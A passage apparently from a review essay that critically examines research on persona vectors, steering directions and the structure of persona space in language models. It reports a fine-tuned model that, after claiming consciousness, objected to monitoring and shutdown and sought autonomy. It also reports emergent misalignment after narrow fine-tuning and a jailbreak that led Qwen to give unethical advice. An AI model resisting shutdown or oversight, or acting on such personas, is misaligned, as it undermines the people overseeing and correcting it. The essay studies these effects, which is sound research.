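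The scoring was also crude, relying on marker words, sentence length and other features of style. Noise in such scores inflates the standard deviation, which shrinks the effect size. The researchers expected equivalent vectors to produce strongly correlated scores, but the correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.41.

In the revised version, the added vectors changed the logits 54% to 105% as much as steering itself did, so they were not in the null space. The model's predictions changed a good deal, but the trait score did not change much. Venkatesh and Kurapath compare the steering vector to a steady wind and the added vector to turbulence. That comparison is reasonable, but it describes vectors with different effects that happen to get the same score, whereas the proposition is about vectors with identical effects.

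Even with a good baseline, a trait vector plus a random perpendicular one would be a weak alternative to the original, because the sum contains all of the original, just as (1, 7) contains all of (1, 0). If the two parts are equally long, the sum has a cosine of 0.71 with the original. The test shows that steering tolerates noise, but it doesn't provide another direction that someone might seriously propose as the trait. The early trait vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted are better alternatives, because they steered the finished model despite pointing well away from its final trait vectors.

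Besides comparing outputs, researchers can record the model's activations when it shows a trait and when it doesn't. If the average activations differ by (1, 0), that is a reason to prefer (1, 0) to (1, 7), even if both steer equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath allow access to activations in their setup, but their formula for equivalence compares only outputs.

### Reading a direction and writing to it

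Reading a direction means projecting activations onto it to detect a trait, and writing to it means steering with it. The best direction for reading may be poor for writing, and vice versa, so activations alone don't settle the question.

Suppose a trait adds (1, 0) to the toy model's activations and the topic of conversation adds (7, 1). The activation is (1, 0) with the trait alone, (7, 1) with the topic alone and (8, 1) with both. Projecting these onto (1, 0) gives 1, 7 and 8, which mostly reflects the topic. Taking their dot products with (1, −7) gives 1, 0 and 1, which isolates the trait. So the researcher should write the trait with (1, 0) but read it with (1, −7), which is 82 degrees away. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) includes a proof that the writing and reading directions can be almost perpendicular, although they must be nearly the same if both vectors have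 lengths near 1.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured the gap in three models. They built a series of directions, ranging from ones that correct for the natural spread of activations, as (1, −7) does, to the plain difference between two averages. To compare the directions fairly, they set the strength of each so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

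The best reading directions correctly ranked an example with the concept against one without it 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the difference of averages. For truthfulness, however, the best reading direction steered only 21% to 64% as well as the difference of averages. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, although the best reading direction was still not the best steering direction.

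Other studies found larger gaps. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) compared directions that detect values in Llama-3.1-8B with directions that steer them, and found them no more similar than expected by chance. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), steering along a direction that detected hallucinations corrected none in any of 42 combinations of model and steering strength.

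The difference of averages isn't always the right direction to steer along either. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The difference between the average activations for the two kinds of question separated them perfectly, but adding it to the activations made the model invent more answers. A second direction, which they took from the model's output vocabulary, had a cosine of only 0.11 with the first but separated the questions almost as well, so reading activations can also fail to single out one direction.

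In a contrasting case, the same model normally wraps its output in formatting marks when it writes JSON. Galeone and colleagues found a single direction that both detected this habit and, when added, stopped it on every query. None of 100 random directions of the same length had any effect. With this control and a clear baseline, the result is much better evidence than two similar scores. Even here, a direction computed from the activations was nearly perpendicular to the one that worked.

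Most trait vectors, like the assistant axis, are differences of averages, so these results support using them for steering more than for monitoring. When used for monitoring, they may pick up the topic along with the character, as (1, 0) did in the toy example. Some of the drift that Lu and colleagues measured in therapy-like and philosophical conversations could be a change of topic, although they also saw the models' behaviour change.

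### The direction of greatest variance

Personality traits show the same split between detecting a trait in a model's activations and steering it. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano and Elizabeth Bennet. The answers gave each character five trait scores, and the accompanying explanations served as its description. The researchers then put each description in the prompt, asked ten unrelated questions and recorded the activations.

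They derived directions from these activations using linear regression and singular value decomposition. Linear regression finds the direction that best predicts a trait score. Singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis, finds the direction of greatest variation without using the scores. They applied each method to activations averaged over the prompt, activations averaged over the reply, and activations from the prompt's last token.

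The regression directions measured personality well. Those from the last token cleanly separated adjectives associated with the high and low ends of each trait, though the researchers hadn't used these adjectives to find the directions. To test steering, the researchers gave the model ten statements, half extraverted and half introverted, and asked it to choose the five that fitted it best. The regression direction from the averaged prompt reliably moved the choices from one extreme to the other. The last-token direction moved them only partway, to a split of about 60% to 40%. The directions of greatest variation had no systematic effect.

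Context could cancel the effect of even the best direction. When the prompt described an extravert, the model kept choosing extraverted statements at every steering strength. The researchers saw little change in open-ended replies. A direction may therefore control a trait in some settings but not others.

The failure of steering along the directions of greatest variation seems to conflict with the assistant axis results, where the first principal component steered about as well as the contrast vector. The results probably differ because the two studies analysed variation in different things. Lu and colleagues analysed role vectors, in which averaging had cancelled most differences other than the role. The components of their persona space accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations from ordinary chat replies, so the largest variation in less carefully averaged activations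 could easily come from something else.

Frising and Balcells found that the directions of greatest variation for different traits tended to line up with one another. This may also have a simpler explanation if they didn't subtract the mean first. Without that step, singular value decomposition of the vectors (100, 3) and (100, −3) gives (1, 0) as the first direction, which captures what the vectors share and misses their only difference. Either way, a first component can be a useful steering direction when the data isolate differences between characters, but it isn't useful just because it comes first.

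The assistant axis is also more convincing evidence than the random additions that steering doesn't single out one direction. The first component and the contrast vector are up to about 45 degrees apart at the middle layer, yet both change how readily a model takes on roles and resists jailbreaks. They aren't interchangeable, because steering Qwen with the first component made it invent human experiences more often and become mystical less often than steering with the contrast vector did. But causal effect alone doesn't show that either direction is the structure responsible for the Assistant, because steering along one also moves the model partly along the other.

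If the effects are linear and two directions work equally well at the same strength, the direction halfway between them must work better than either, by about 8% when they are 45 degrees apart. Researchers could test this by steering with the halfway direction, and then with the part of each vector that is perpendicular to the other. If the perpendicular part of the contrast vector still made the model more like the Assistant, the first component would not capture everything that has this effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath propose narrowing the candidates further by assuming, for instance, that the underlying factors are statistically independent or that a vector's effect stays the same across several kinds of prompt. Those assumptions would need evidence, since traits in these models often change together.

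## How many dimensions persona space has, and what sets them

Steering experiments don't single out one direction as the Assistant, but a character might instead be a region of persona space. Such a region would be a definite structure only if different samples of characters gave roughly the same dimensions. Lu and colleagues describe the space as low-dimensional, and Beckmann and Butlin take the small number of dimensions as a good sign that persona vectors form a structured space.

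### Components from roles and from traits

Lu and colleagues counted how many principal components it took to explain 70% of the variation in their role vectors, starting with the components that explain the most. They needed 4 for Gemma 2 27B, 8 for Qwen3-32B and 19 for Llama 3.3 70B. If the role vectors had varied equally in every direction open to them, they would have needed more than 260 for each model.

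The 70% applies only to differences between role averages. In ordinary chat replies, the components accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects content and syntax.

The first component is much the same in all three models, but the later ones differ:

| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components for 70% of role variation | 4 | 8 | 19 |
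| Second role component | informal (chef, bartender) to systematic (synthesizer, theorist) | collective (swarm, hive) to individual (procrastinator, amateur) | collective (egregore, swarm) to individual (teenager, amateur) |
| Third role component | solitary (archaeologist, collector) to relational (teacher, tutor) | empathetic (caregiver, counselor) to blunt (hacker, spy) | passionate (idealist, survivor) to robotic (robot, mathematician) |
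| Components for 70% of trait variation | 4 | 4 | 7 |

The roles' loadings on the third component have a correlation of 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and neither model's component correlates much with Gemma's. Lu and colleagues chose the labels for each component by looking at the roles at each end, and they put question marks after those for the third. The roles at the ends can change a lot when the direction changes only a little. For example, the third components of Gemma's base and trained versions have a cosine similarity of 0.83, but the top five roles at one end have only the philosopher in common. One version's list includes archaeologist, collector and composer, and the other's includes simulacrum, virus and purist.

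The last row of the table comes from a rerun with 240 trait vectors instead of role vectors. In Gemma and Qwen, the first component runs from calm and methodical to edgy and mercurial. In Llama, it runs from diplomatic and supportive to flippant, petty and bitter, so it has more to do with how the character treats other people.

The later trait components agree better across models than the later role components do, and the correlations on the first three trait components are all at least 0.70. This may be partly because the three models had almost exactly the same list of traits, while their sets of role vectors differed in size. Many roles entered the role analysis twice, as "fully" and "somewhat" versions. Those pairs can't be the only reason for the low component counts, because the trait analysis had no such pairs and needed no more components than the role analysis in any model.

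Llama needed the most components both times. It may represent finer distinctions between characters, but noise could also contribute. A role needed only ten accepted replies to be included, and an average of ten replies is much noisier than an average of a thousand. Noise spreads over many directions, which raises the number of components needed. Llama had the fewest role vectors, which suggests that more of its roles were close to the ten-reply minimum.

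### Competence, warmth and human impressions

A larger set of traits gives a different pair of leading components. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) studied 385 scales, such as warm–cold and precise–vague, in Qwen2.5-7B. The scales come from an online quiz in which volunteers rate fictional characters. For each end of a scale, the researchers asked the model to play five characters whom the volunteers had rated near that end, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, "known for being cunning". The model responded to ten everyday scenarios three times as each character, giving 150 replies per end. The researchers filtered the replies and subtracted one end's average from the other's in the usual way.

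The first component accounts for 37% of the variation among the 385 vectors and concerns competence, with scales such as knowledgeable–ignorant and diligent–lazy. The second accounts for 22% and concerns warmth, with scales such as friendly–unfriendly and cruel–kind. Psychologists have found similar dimensions in people's impressions of one another since the 1960s.

To compare the model with people in more detail, Geng and colleagues used the Mantel test, which compares two tables of relationships between traits. A direct comparison isn't possible because a trait vector has 3,584 numbers, while a trait's human ratings cover 2,000 characters. In the human table, the entry for two traits is the correlation between their average ratings across the characters. In the model's table, it is the correlation between the two trait vectors, which is nearly the same as their cosine. With 385 traits,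 each table covers 73,920 different pairs, and the Mantel statistic is the correlation between the two tables' entries for those pairs.

Suppose there are only three traits. In the human table, warm and friendly correlate at 0.8, warm and precise at 0.1, and friendly and precise at 0. In the model's table, the same pairs have values of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The Mantel statistic is 0.997 because the pattern is nearly the same, even though the model's values are less spread out. To see how much agreement could arise by chance, the researcher shuffles the trait names in one table and recomputes the statistic. Swapping "warm" and "precise" in the model's table reorders its values to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and the statistic drops to −0.74.

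The real statistic was 0.77, while the shuffled values had a standard deviation of 0.004 around zero. Near-synonyms could inflate the result, since any model that represents "friendly" and "warm" as similar will get those pairs right. So Geng and colleagues grouped scales linked by human correlations of at least 0.8, positive or negative, and removed all pairs within a group. The statistic for the remaining 58,623 pairs was still 0.71.

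The choice of characters may inflate the statistic in another way. Geng and colleagues used the human ratings to select characters for each scale, so two scales with similar ratings will tend to have the same characters at each end, although the paper says each vector was built without information about how traits relate to one another. Only 877 different characters filled the 3,850 places across the 385 scales, so each served about four scales on average. When the model plays the same characters for two traits, the vectors are likely to be similar whatever the model associates with the traits themselves.

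A control in the appendix roughly measures how much this matters. On the 220 scales where every version of the prompt worked, prompts with both character and trait gave a statistic of 0.775, and prompts with the trait alone gave 0.635. The lower figure is the safer estimate of the agreement, and it is still far above chance. Some of the gap may have a harmless cause, because the model often wouldn't act out the cruel or dishonest end of a scale unless it had a character to play.

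Geng and colleagues also tested whether the vectors could predict human ratings of characters the model hadn't played. They ran quoted lines from 256 of these characters through the model and projected the activations onto the trait vectors. The median correlation between a character's projections and its human ratings was 0.33 over all the scales. The projections failed most clearly for characters who talk differently from how they behave. For example, Aladdin's clever talk made him score as studious and disciplined, while people see him as spontaneous. The researchers didn't steer the model with the vectors, so their evidence is about what the model represents, not whether these components control the characters it plays.

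Human ratings of characters also have few main dimensions. *Archetypometrics of 'Friends'* (2026) describes an analysis of ratings from the same quiz project, in which six dimensions account for 74.6% of the variation across 2,000 characters and 464 scales. According to *Ousiometrics* (2021), the first dimension runs from Fool to Hero, with scales such as incompetent–capable and stupid–intelligent, and the second runs from Angel to Demon. So the first dimension is competence and the second is goodness, much as in Qwen. Unlike the assistant axis, the second dimension separates the angel from the demon.

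This makes low dimensionality weaker evidence of internal structure. If a network has learned how people write about characters, a few components would probably capture most of the variation, whether the network stored characters in a dedicated space or only associated the same words that people do.

### How the sample sets the order

Suppose 100 characters differ only in competence and warmth. Sixty score 0 on warmth and are split evenly between +2 and −2 on competence. The other 40 score 0 on competence and are split evenly between +2 and −2 on warmth. The variance in competence is 60 × 4 / 100 = 2.4 and the variance in warmth is 40 × 4 / 100 = 1.6, so competence is the first principal component and accounts for 60% of the total variance. If 40 characters varied in competence and 60 in warmth, the first component would turn 90 degrees to warmth, even though the model would represent each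 character exactly as before.

The number of dimensions can also change. If 95 characters vary in competence and 5 in warmth, the variances are 3.8 and 0.2. One component now explains 95% of the total variance, so a researcher who counts the components needed to reach 90% would report a one-dimensional space.

The contrast vector is less sensitive to these choices. The average role is at (0, 0) in all three versions of the example, so if the default Assistant is at (3, 3), the contrast vector is (3, 3) in each. It would change only if the new characters changed the average, whereas the first component depends on how widely characters spread in each direction.

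Real samples show the same effect. When Qin and colleagues used social roles ranging from individuals to global bodies, the first component was social scale. In the trait studies, the components depend on how many scales of each kind are included, rather than how many characters. The quiz has many scales about intellect and diligence, which may be why competence comes first. In Lu and colleagues' trait analysis of Qwen3-32B, the clearest contrast in warmth appears only on the third component, which runs from benevolent and forgiving to cynical and callous.

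How fully the researcher describes each character also matters. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) began with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, decision style and background. In a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the average distance between the personas' activations fell from 14.38 to under 6 as detail was added, although one would expect more detail to make them more distinct. A tighter cluster doesn't necessarily have fewer dimensions, but noise makes up a larger part of its variation, so a dimension count from richly described personas may be less reliable.

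### Three other ways to count

Choosing a threshold such as 70% or 90% is somewhat arbitrary, so some researchers use the participation ratio instead:

effective dimensions = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

The participation ratio is 2 when two variances are equal and approaches 1 as one becomes much larger than the other. It is 4² / (5.76 + 2.56) = 1.92 for variances of 2.4 and 1.6, and 1.10 for variances of 3.8 and 0.2.

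Geng and colleagues report a participation ratio of 5.16 for their 385 trait vectors, which means about five effective dimensions. The first two components explain 59% of the variation and the third less than 10%, so explaining 70% takes at least four. Explaining 90% takes 21. The same data can therefore support a count of two main dimensions, about five or 21, depending on the criterion.

Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, applied a version of this measure to eight vectors for styles of reasoning, such as planner, explorer and verifier. The effective number of dimensions ranged from 1.85 to 3.74 across four models, so the vectors overlap heavily. Readings on these vectors did not clearly outperform readings on random directions at predicting whether an answer was correct. We may therefore learn little about personas in particular from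 a compact set of persona vectors.

Fine-tuning can also change the number of dimensions. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* reports that after training on insecure code, a Qwen3 model represented a set of persona prompts with fewer effective dimensions, especially in its last layers.

Even a single character may need several dimensions. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, Malik and ElSherief (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish activations with a persona instruction from activations without one. They removed the direction the classifier relied on, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this until a classifier did little better than chance. The removed directions span the persona's subspace. In Llama-3-8B, shrinking the activations within that subspace significantly weakened five of six personas. The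 subspaces had fewer dimensions in Llama than in Qwen2.5-7B.

Most of these personas are simple ones, such as using emoji, writing in capitals or sounding frustrated. The researchers also averaged activations over the whole prompt, including the instruction itself, so some of the directions may represent the instruction's wording rather than the character.

### Measuring along a curve

All these counts except the nullspace method assume that straight lines describe the cloud of characters well, so they can overcount dimensions when the cloud is curved. For points spread evenly around a circle, principal component analysis finds two equal components, but the circle's intrinsic dimension is one because the only possible movement is forwards or backwards along it.

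*PersonaManifold* estimates the intrinsic dimension of persona space in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model took on about 2,000 personas, 1,500 of them short synthetic descriptions and 500 literary characters, and answered 40 questions adapted from personality tests as each one. The researchers took the activation at the last token of each answer, subtracted the activation without a persona, and averaged the results. They then estimated how many directions matter near each persona, using two methods that agreed closely.

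The estimates were 15 to 17 dimensions in Mistral-7B, 17 to 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and 20 to 23 in Llama-3.1-8B. Principal component analysis of the same activations needed 200 to 500 components to retain 99% of the variation.

At layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate was 17 or 18 dimensions, whereas Geng and colleagues found 5.16 effective dimensions at the same layer of the same model. The difference must therefore come from the methods. One team sampled personas and the other sampled trait vectors, and they used different measures. Noise may also contribute, because it makes a neighbourhood look higher-dimensional, and an average of 40 single-token activations is likely to be noisier than an average over all the tokens of many replies.

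The researchers also measured distances between personas along the surface. They linked each persona to its nearest neighbours and took the length of the shortest path through these links. They rescaled each step so that differences count for more in directions where neighbours vary little. If neighbours have a variance of 4 in one direction and 1 in another, a step of 2 has a length of 2 / √4 = 1 in the first direction and 2 / √1 = 2 in the second.

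To see which distance is more meaningful, they tested it on triplets of personas. Each triplet has an anchor, a second persona that behaves much like it and a third that behaves very differently, judged by their answers to situational questions. A distance gets the triplet right if it places the similar persona closer to the anchor. Guessing would be right half the time. In Llama, the results were:

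| Distance | Triplets right |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 62.1% |
| Straight line, rescaled by direction | 64.3% |
| Path through neighbours, not rescaled | 65.8% |
| Path through neighbours, rescaled | 68.2% |

Following the path adds 3.7 percentage points, rescaling adds 2.2, and together they add 6.1, so the two improvements seem nearly independent. The other two models gained 5.5 and 5.1 points. The gain in Llama is about a third of the best distance's margin over guessing, so curvature and uneven scaling seem to matter. But even the best distance gets almost a third of the triplets wrong, although the researchers chose triplets in which the dissimilar persona was at least three times as far from the anchor in behaviour. These averages therefore leave out much of what makes two characters behave alike, whatever the shape of the surface.

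The evidence that the surface itself is curved is weaker. For about 60% of random pairs of personas, the path between them was more than 1.2 times as long as the straight line. But a path that has to step from persona to persona zigzags, so it would be longer than the straight line even in a flat cloud. The rescaling also puts the two lengths in different units. The researchers tested their distances on artificial surfaces where they knew the answer, but the most useful comparison would be a flat cloud with the same number of points and dimensions as the real one, and the same uneven spread.

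The researchers also found that curvature varied by type of persona. Professions such as teacher and engineer lay in areas where neighbourhoods converge, as on a sphere, and fictional characters in areas where they diverge, as on a saddle. The difference remained when they compared only personas in equally crowded areas, so uneven sampling may not be the cause. But most of the professions presumably came from the synthetic descriptions, while the literary characters came from a separate collection, and this comparison can't rule out that the difference comes from how the two sources describe people. The reported lack of correlation between crowding and curvature is also hard to reconcile with the description of professions as dense clusters and fictional characters as isolated.

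Steering experiments give some practical support for following the curve. The researchers steered models to points between two personas, along the straight line or along the curved path. In Llama, following the path raised a measure of the character's consistency from 0.58 to 0.72 for the quarter of pairs whose path was longest relative to the straight line. Across dialogues from all kinds of pairs, human raters scored the path 3.82 out of 5 for naturalness and the straight line 3.41. When the path was nearly straight, the two methods did about equally well.

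### What survives a change of sample

Yoo and colleagues recovered the assistant axis in English from a small sample of the original roles and questions. Resampling from the same list of characters is an easy test, and the contrast vector depends mainly on the average of the roles, so this result doesn't show that the components would reappear with a different list.

Changing the language is a harder test, because the roles and the network stay the same but the text changes. The average cosine with the English axis was 0.846 for languages with plenty of text online, 0.777 for those with a moderate amount and 0.577 for those with little. The model also played roles less fully in languages with less text, with 82%, 68% and 38% of replies in the three groups scored as full role-play. Weaker role-play doesn't fully explain the lower cosines, because the trend remained when the researchers included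 every reply. Scarcity of text doesn't fully explain them either, because the Chinese axis had a cosine of only 0.621 with the English one, even though Chinese is among the languages with the most text and Qwen comes from a Chinese company.

Most of these studies find two contrasts, one between careful, capable characters and impulsive or fantastical ones, and one between kind characters and hostile ones. These contrasts appear with different lists and in several models, and ordinary people's ratings of fictional characters contain similar ones. The order of the two contrasts changes with the list, and sometimes a single component mixes them, as in the trait analysis of Llama. The later components and the total number of dimensions are much less stable and depend on the characters, the model, the amount of noise and the counting method.

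Comparing first components may therefore be the wrong test of whether persona space is definite. In the example with 100 characters, changing the numbers turned the first component by 90 degrees, but the plane containing both components stayed the same. Researchers could make several lists of characters from unrelated sources, extract the main components from each list in one model, and measure how much the resulting subspaces overlap. A large overlap would be good evidence for a shared space, even if no single axis in it were fixed.

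## Whether persona space contains regions with boundaries

Even if different lists of characters gave the same persona space, that space could be continuous, with the Assistant shading into a coach, the coach into a guru and the guru into a mystic. Any line between two characters would then be the researcher's choice. Beckmann and Butlin suspect that the space is more divided than this, and they build up to that view through three hypotheses, each stronger than the last.

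### Three hypotheses

They first propose that persona vectors are gateway features, meaning single directions that change a model's behaviour in most or all contexts. In one of their examples, a model was fine-tuned to answer a coding question with a command that deletes every file in a folder. When it was then asked whom it would invite to dinner, it named Hitler. The training contained nothing about dinner guests, so the model must already have been able to give such answers, and the training made them accessible. The proposal also fits the finding that steering works in a narrow band of middle layers and does almost nothing in late ones, as one would expect if the direction selects among later computations. But "most or all contexts" is probably too strong for fine-tuned models, because Li and colleagues found that the misbehaviour faded on prompts unlike the training data.

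The second hypothesis is that these vectors form a low-dimensional persona space, so that a model's character at a given moment is its position in that space. Beckmann and Butlin call the evidence promising but limited, because it comes only from Lu and colleagues' study.

If the third hypothesis is right, characters have boundaries because persona space contains basins of attraction, a term from the study of moving systems. A marble released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom, and it rolls back after a small push. Beckmann and Butlin look for regions of persona space that are similarly "privileged", meaning the model tends to end up there, and "sticky", meaning it resists leaving. As in the first hypothesis, the region must also make a broad and coherent set of behaviours available. The model could then move within a region as a person changes mood, but it would change character if it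 moved to another region.

Something can resist being moved without tending toward a particular position, and the reverse is also true. A heavy crate on a flat floor is hard to move, but it doesn't tend toward any spot. A weathervane in a place with a prevailing wind usually points the same way, but it turns as soon as the wind does.

### The Assistant, "evil" and Aura

Beckmann and Butlin name three candidate regions and are most confident about the Assistant. It is clearly privileged, because developers train the model to favour it and the model adopts it unless prompted otherwise. As evidence that it is sticky, they cite a conversation run by Lu and colleagues in which the model left the Assistant's range only after a user kept pressing it about its own experience. But Lu and colleagues also saw models leave when users simply confided in them, and concluded that post-training only "loosely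 tethers" models to this region.

The second candidate is the "evil" character of emergent misalignment. It seems privileged because models trained on bad medical advice or extreme sports adopt it and end up with similar internal directions, even though neither kind of training data requires an evil character. Li and colleagues' results for insecure code weaken that evidence.

Beckmann and Butlin cite *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, as showing that a model is hard to steer back once a conversation has taken it into the evil region. But in the experiment, the change in character came from fine-tuning. Berczi and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on harmless facts about Hitler's life, which made it answer as Hitler. They then filled the prompt with ordinary AI answers, such as one explaining that it doesn't wear glasses because it has no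 physical form. After two passes through the training data, these answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment score, but after five passes they recovered only 14%. More training therefore made the character harder to override. Because training changes the network itself, this doesn't show that an unaltered model would be hard to steer out of a character it had slipped into during a conversation.

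The third candidate, Aura, takes its name from the philosopher David Chalmers. People write to him to say that they have cultivated a conscious and remarkably capable entity through long exchanges with a chatbot. The model in Lu and colleagues' conversation came to talk in much the same way. Beckmann and Butlin also describe an experiment by Chua and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on 600 short question-and-answer pairs in which it claimed to be conscious. The model then also objected to monitoring and shutdown, said it wanted autonomy and claimed moral status. The training had covered only the claim to be conscious, so the appearance of the other traits is good evidence that Aura is a coherent character.

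The evidence that Aura is sticky is much weaker. Beckmann and Butlin point out that the model stops being Aura only under active pressure, by which they apparently mean activation capping. But capping would push the model back towards the Assistant whether or not Aura was sticky. The user in that conversation also kept to the same subject, so we don't know whether the model would have remained Aura if asked about something unrelated, such as spreadsheets.

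Beckmann and Butlin describe the model's movement towards Aura as a steady drift. If the user's pressure grew gradually, a model leaving a basin should move little at first and then quickly. A steady drift looks more like movement along a slope, although a single axis might not show a boundary that lies in another direction.

### How models drift in conversation

Lu and colleagues studied drift more systematically in four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. For each kind, they wrote five user profiles and had a language model propose 20 topics per profile, which made 100 conversations. One profile described a perfectionist graduate student who wanted to understand why an advisor's minor criticisms felt like a threat. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each played the user in a full set of conversations, so that the results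 would not depend on one model's habits. The model under test had no system prompt.

As noted earlier, the models mostly stayed in the Assistant's range when helping with code or writing but drifted in the other two kinds of conversation. This happened whichever model played the user, though the tested models differed somewhat. Llama drifted most in philosophical discussions and least when helping with writing. Gemma also drifted in some writing tasks, probably because users asked for a particular creative voice.

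Real users might cause less drift than the simulated users, who were told that the purpose was "evoking interesting persona behavior". An ordinary person asking for help doesn't have that aim. People checked that the transcripts read naturally, but that doesn't remove this bias.

Lu and colleagues studied what moved the models by converting about 15,000 user messages per model into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then using a form of linear regression. The latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position (an R squared of 0.53 to 0.77). Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the Assistant, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its own experience led to replies far from the Assistant. The same messages predicted only 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous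 reply.

### A basin or a weathervane

Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on the latest message than on where it was before. This counts somewhat against the idea of a basin, a region the model resists leaving, because a model should respond differently to the same message depending on whether it is already in the basin. If the latest message largely determines the position, the model may seem to stay in a region only because the user hasn't changed the subject.

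A system with no memory could produce both figures, so the low figure for change does not establish that the model resists being moved by messages. Suppose each position is the sum of a part set by the latest message, with a variance of 0.65, and random noise that is new each turn, with a variance of 0.35. The message then explains 65% of the variation in position. Suppose also that successive messages are similar, as they usually are in a conversation, so that the parts they set have a correlation of 0.56.

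The change between two replies then has a variance of 2 × 0.65 × 0.44 + 2 × 0.35 = 1.27, where 0.44 is 1 − 0.56. The latest message explains only 0.65 × 0.44² = 0.13 of this, so R squared is 0.10. Messages predict the change poorly, even though the model has no inertia, because the change includes noise from both replies and the topic changes little between them.

The regression doesn't rule out inertia either. As Lu and colleagues acknowledge, each message depends on the conversation so far, so it also carries information about the model's earlier positions. A user who has spent ten turns drawing out Aura will write a different eleventh message from a user who has been fixing a spreadsheet. The obvious experiment is to send the same message after different histories and see whether the replies fall in different places. Lu and colleagues don't report this experiment, or the simpler check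 of adding the model's previous position to the regression to see whether it improves the prediction.

The best evidence for a basin comes from a conversation in which a jailbreak made Qwen play an information broker. Without capping, Qwen at first gave unethical advice, and its projection was far from the Assistant's range. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After enough of these, Qwen's projection returned to the Assistant's range, even though the jailbreak was still in the conversation. When the user next asked about obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns, though it had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions. Lu and colleagues call this an "Assistant attractor".

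The refusals are stronger evidence than the return to the Assistant, because practical questions bring out the Assistant anyway, and a persona that depended only on the current question would also have returned. But the passport request was itself harmful, and Qwen treated it differently from earlier harmful requests, which suggests that something carried over from the previous turns. This evidence is suggestive at best, since it comes from one conversation and the harmful questions were not identical.

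### The pull of the default

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of a pull towards the Assistant. In the study, seven models played eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. As the dialogues went on, the models showed less knowledge of their characters, sounded less like them and broke character more often. Their scores on a Big Five questionnaire also moved away from the character's traits and towards those of the same model with no character assigned. The dialogues fitted well within the models' context windows, so the original instruction was still in context.

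The decline was steeper when the user asked for recipes and travel plans, as either account would predict. But it also happened in interviews about the character's life and favourite books. Such questions call for the character, so a model that simply followed the latest message should have stayed in character. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, a study of personas in context, also describes a drive for self-consistency, in which models act on personas that match the behaviour already in their context. A hundred rounds of speaking as Lestat should therefore have made the model more likely to continue as Lestat.

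The model most likely returns to its default because the instruction loses influence as more text follows it. This supports the claim that the Assistant is privileged, but it is little evidence of how hard it is to dislodge the model from that default. It also suggests that Lestat and HAL are not regions the model tends to stay in.

A direct measurement of the pull would need to distinguish it from random variation. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025), a study of how models lose track of a user's goal, measured how far a model's predictions diverged from those of GPT-4.1 at each turn. It regressed the next change on the current divergence and treated a negative slope as a sign of a restoring force. But independent random draws also give a negative slope, because a high draw is usually followed by a lower one. For such draws, the slope is −1 and the correlation is about −0.71.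 A gradual return over several turns would give a slope between 0 and −1. The same regression on the assistant axis could therefore distinguish a gradual return from independent draws, provided that it also accounted for each new message.

Conversations between copies of one model remove the human user but make the problem harder, because each copy's input comes from the other. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, recount Anthropic's finding that over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic exchanges. The model clearly tends to enter this "spiritual bliss" state, but a system that only follows its input could also reach it if each copy returns a slightly more intense version of what it receives.

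Ko and Geiping had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics, and found that different models' conversations ended in different areas. Their main measure of separation is unconvincing. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's replies, and they count any score above 1 as separation. But the average distance includes both models' spreads, so the score exceeds 1 even when the two sets of replies coincide. For example, if both models' replies were split evenly between −1 and +1, the score would be 2. Four of the eight scores they report are below 2. Repeated runs did return to similar areas, which is better evidence of separation.

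When two different models debated, each tended to move towards the area where its partner usually ended up, so even these end states depend on the input. More importantly, the areas come from the text of different models, so they can't show whether a single network has several characters with boundaries between them.

### Three signs of a boundary

A boundary could show up as a gap in density, with the model's activations clustering in some places and rarely falling in between. The existing maps of persona space are poor evidence for this because researchers chose the characters. If they chose accountants and ghosts but nothing in between, the map will have a gap whatever the network is like. A fair test would use conversations in which nobody assigns a character. Researchers could start by counting how many of the thousands of replies from the drift experiments fall at each position, which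 would show whether there is one peak or several. The count should cover several dimensions, because two separate clusters can overlap on the assistant axis, as the pirate and the ghost did. None of these studies reports such a test.

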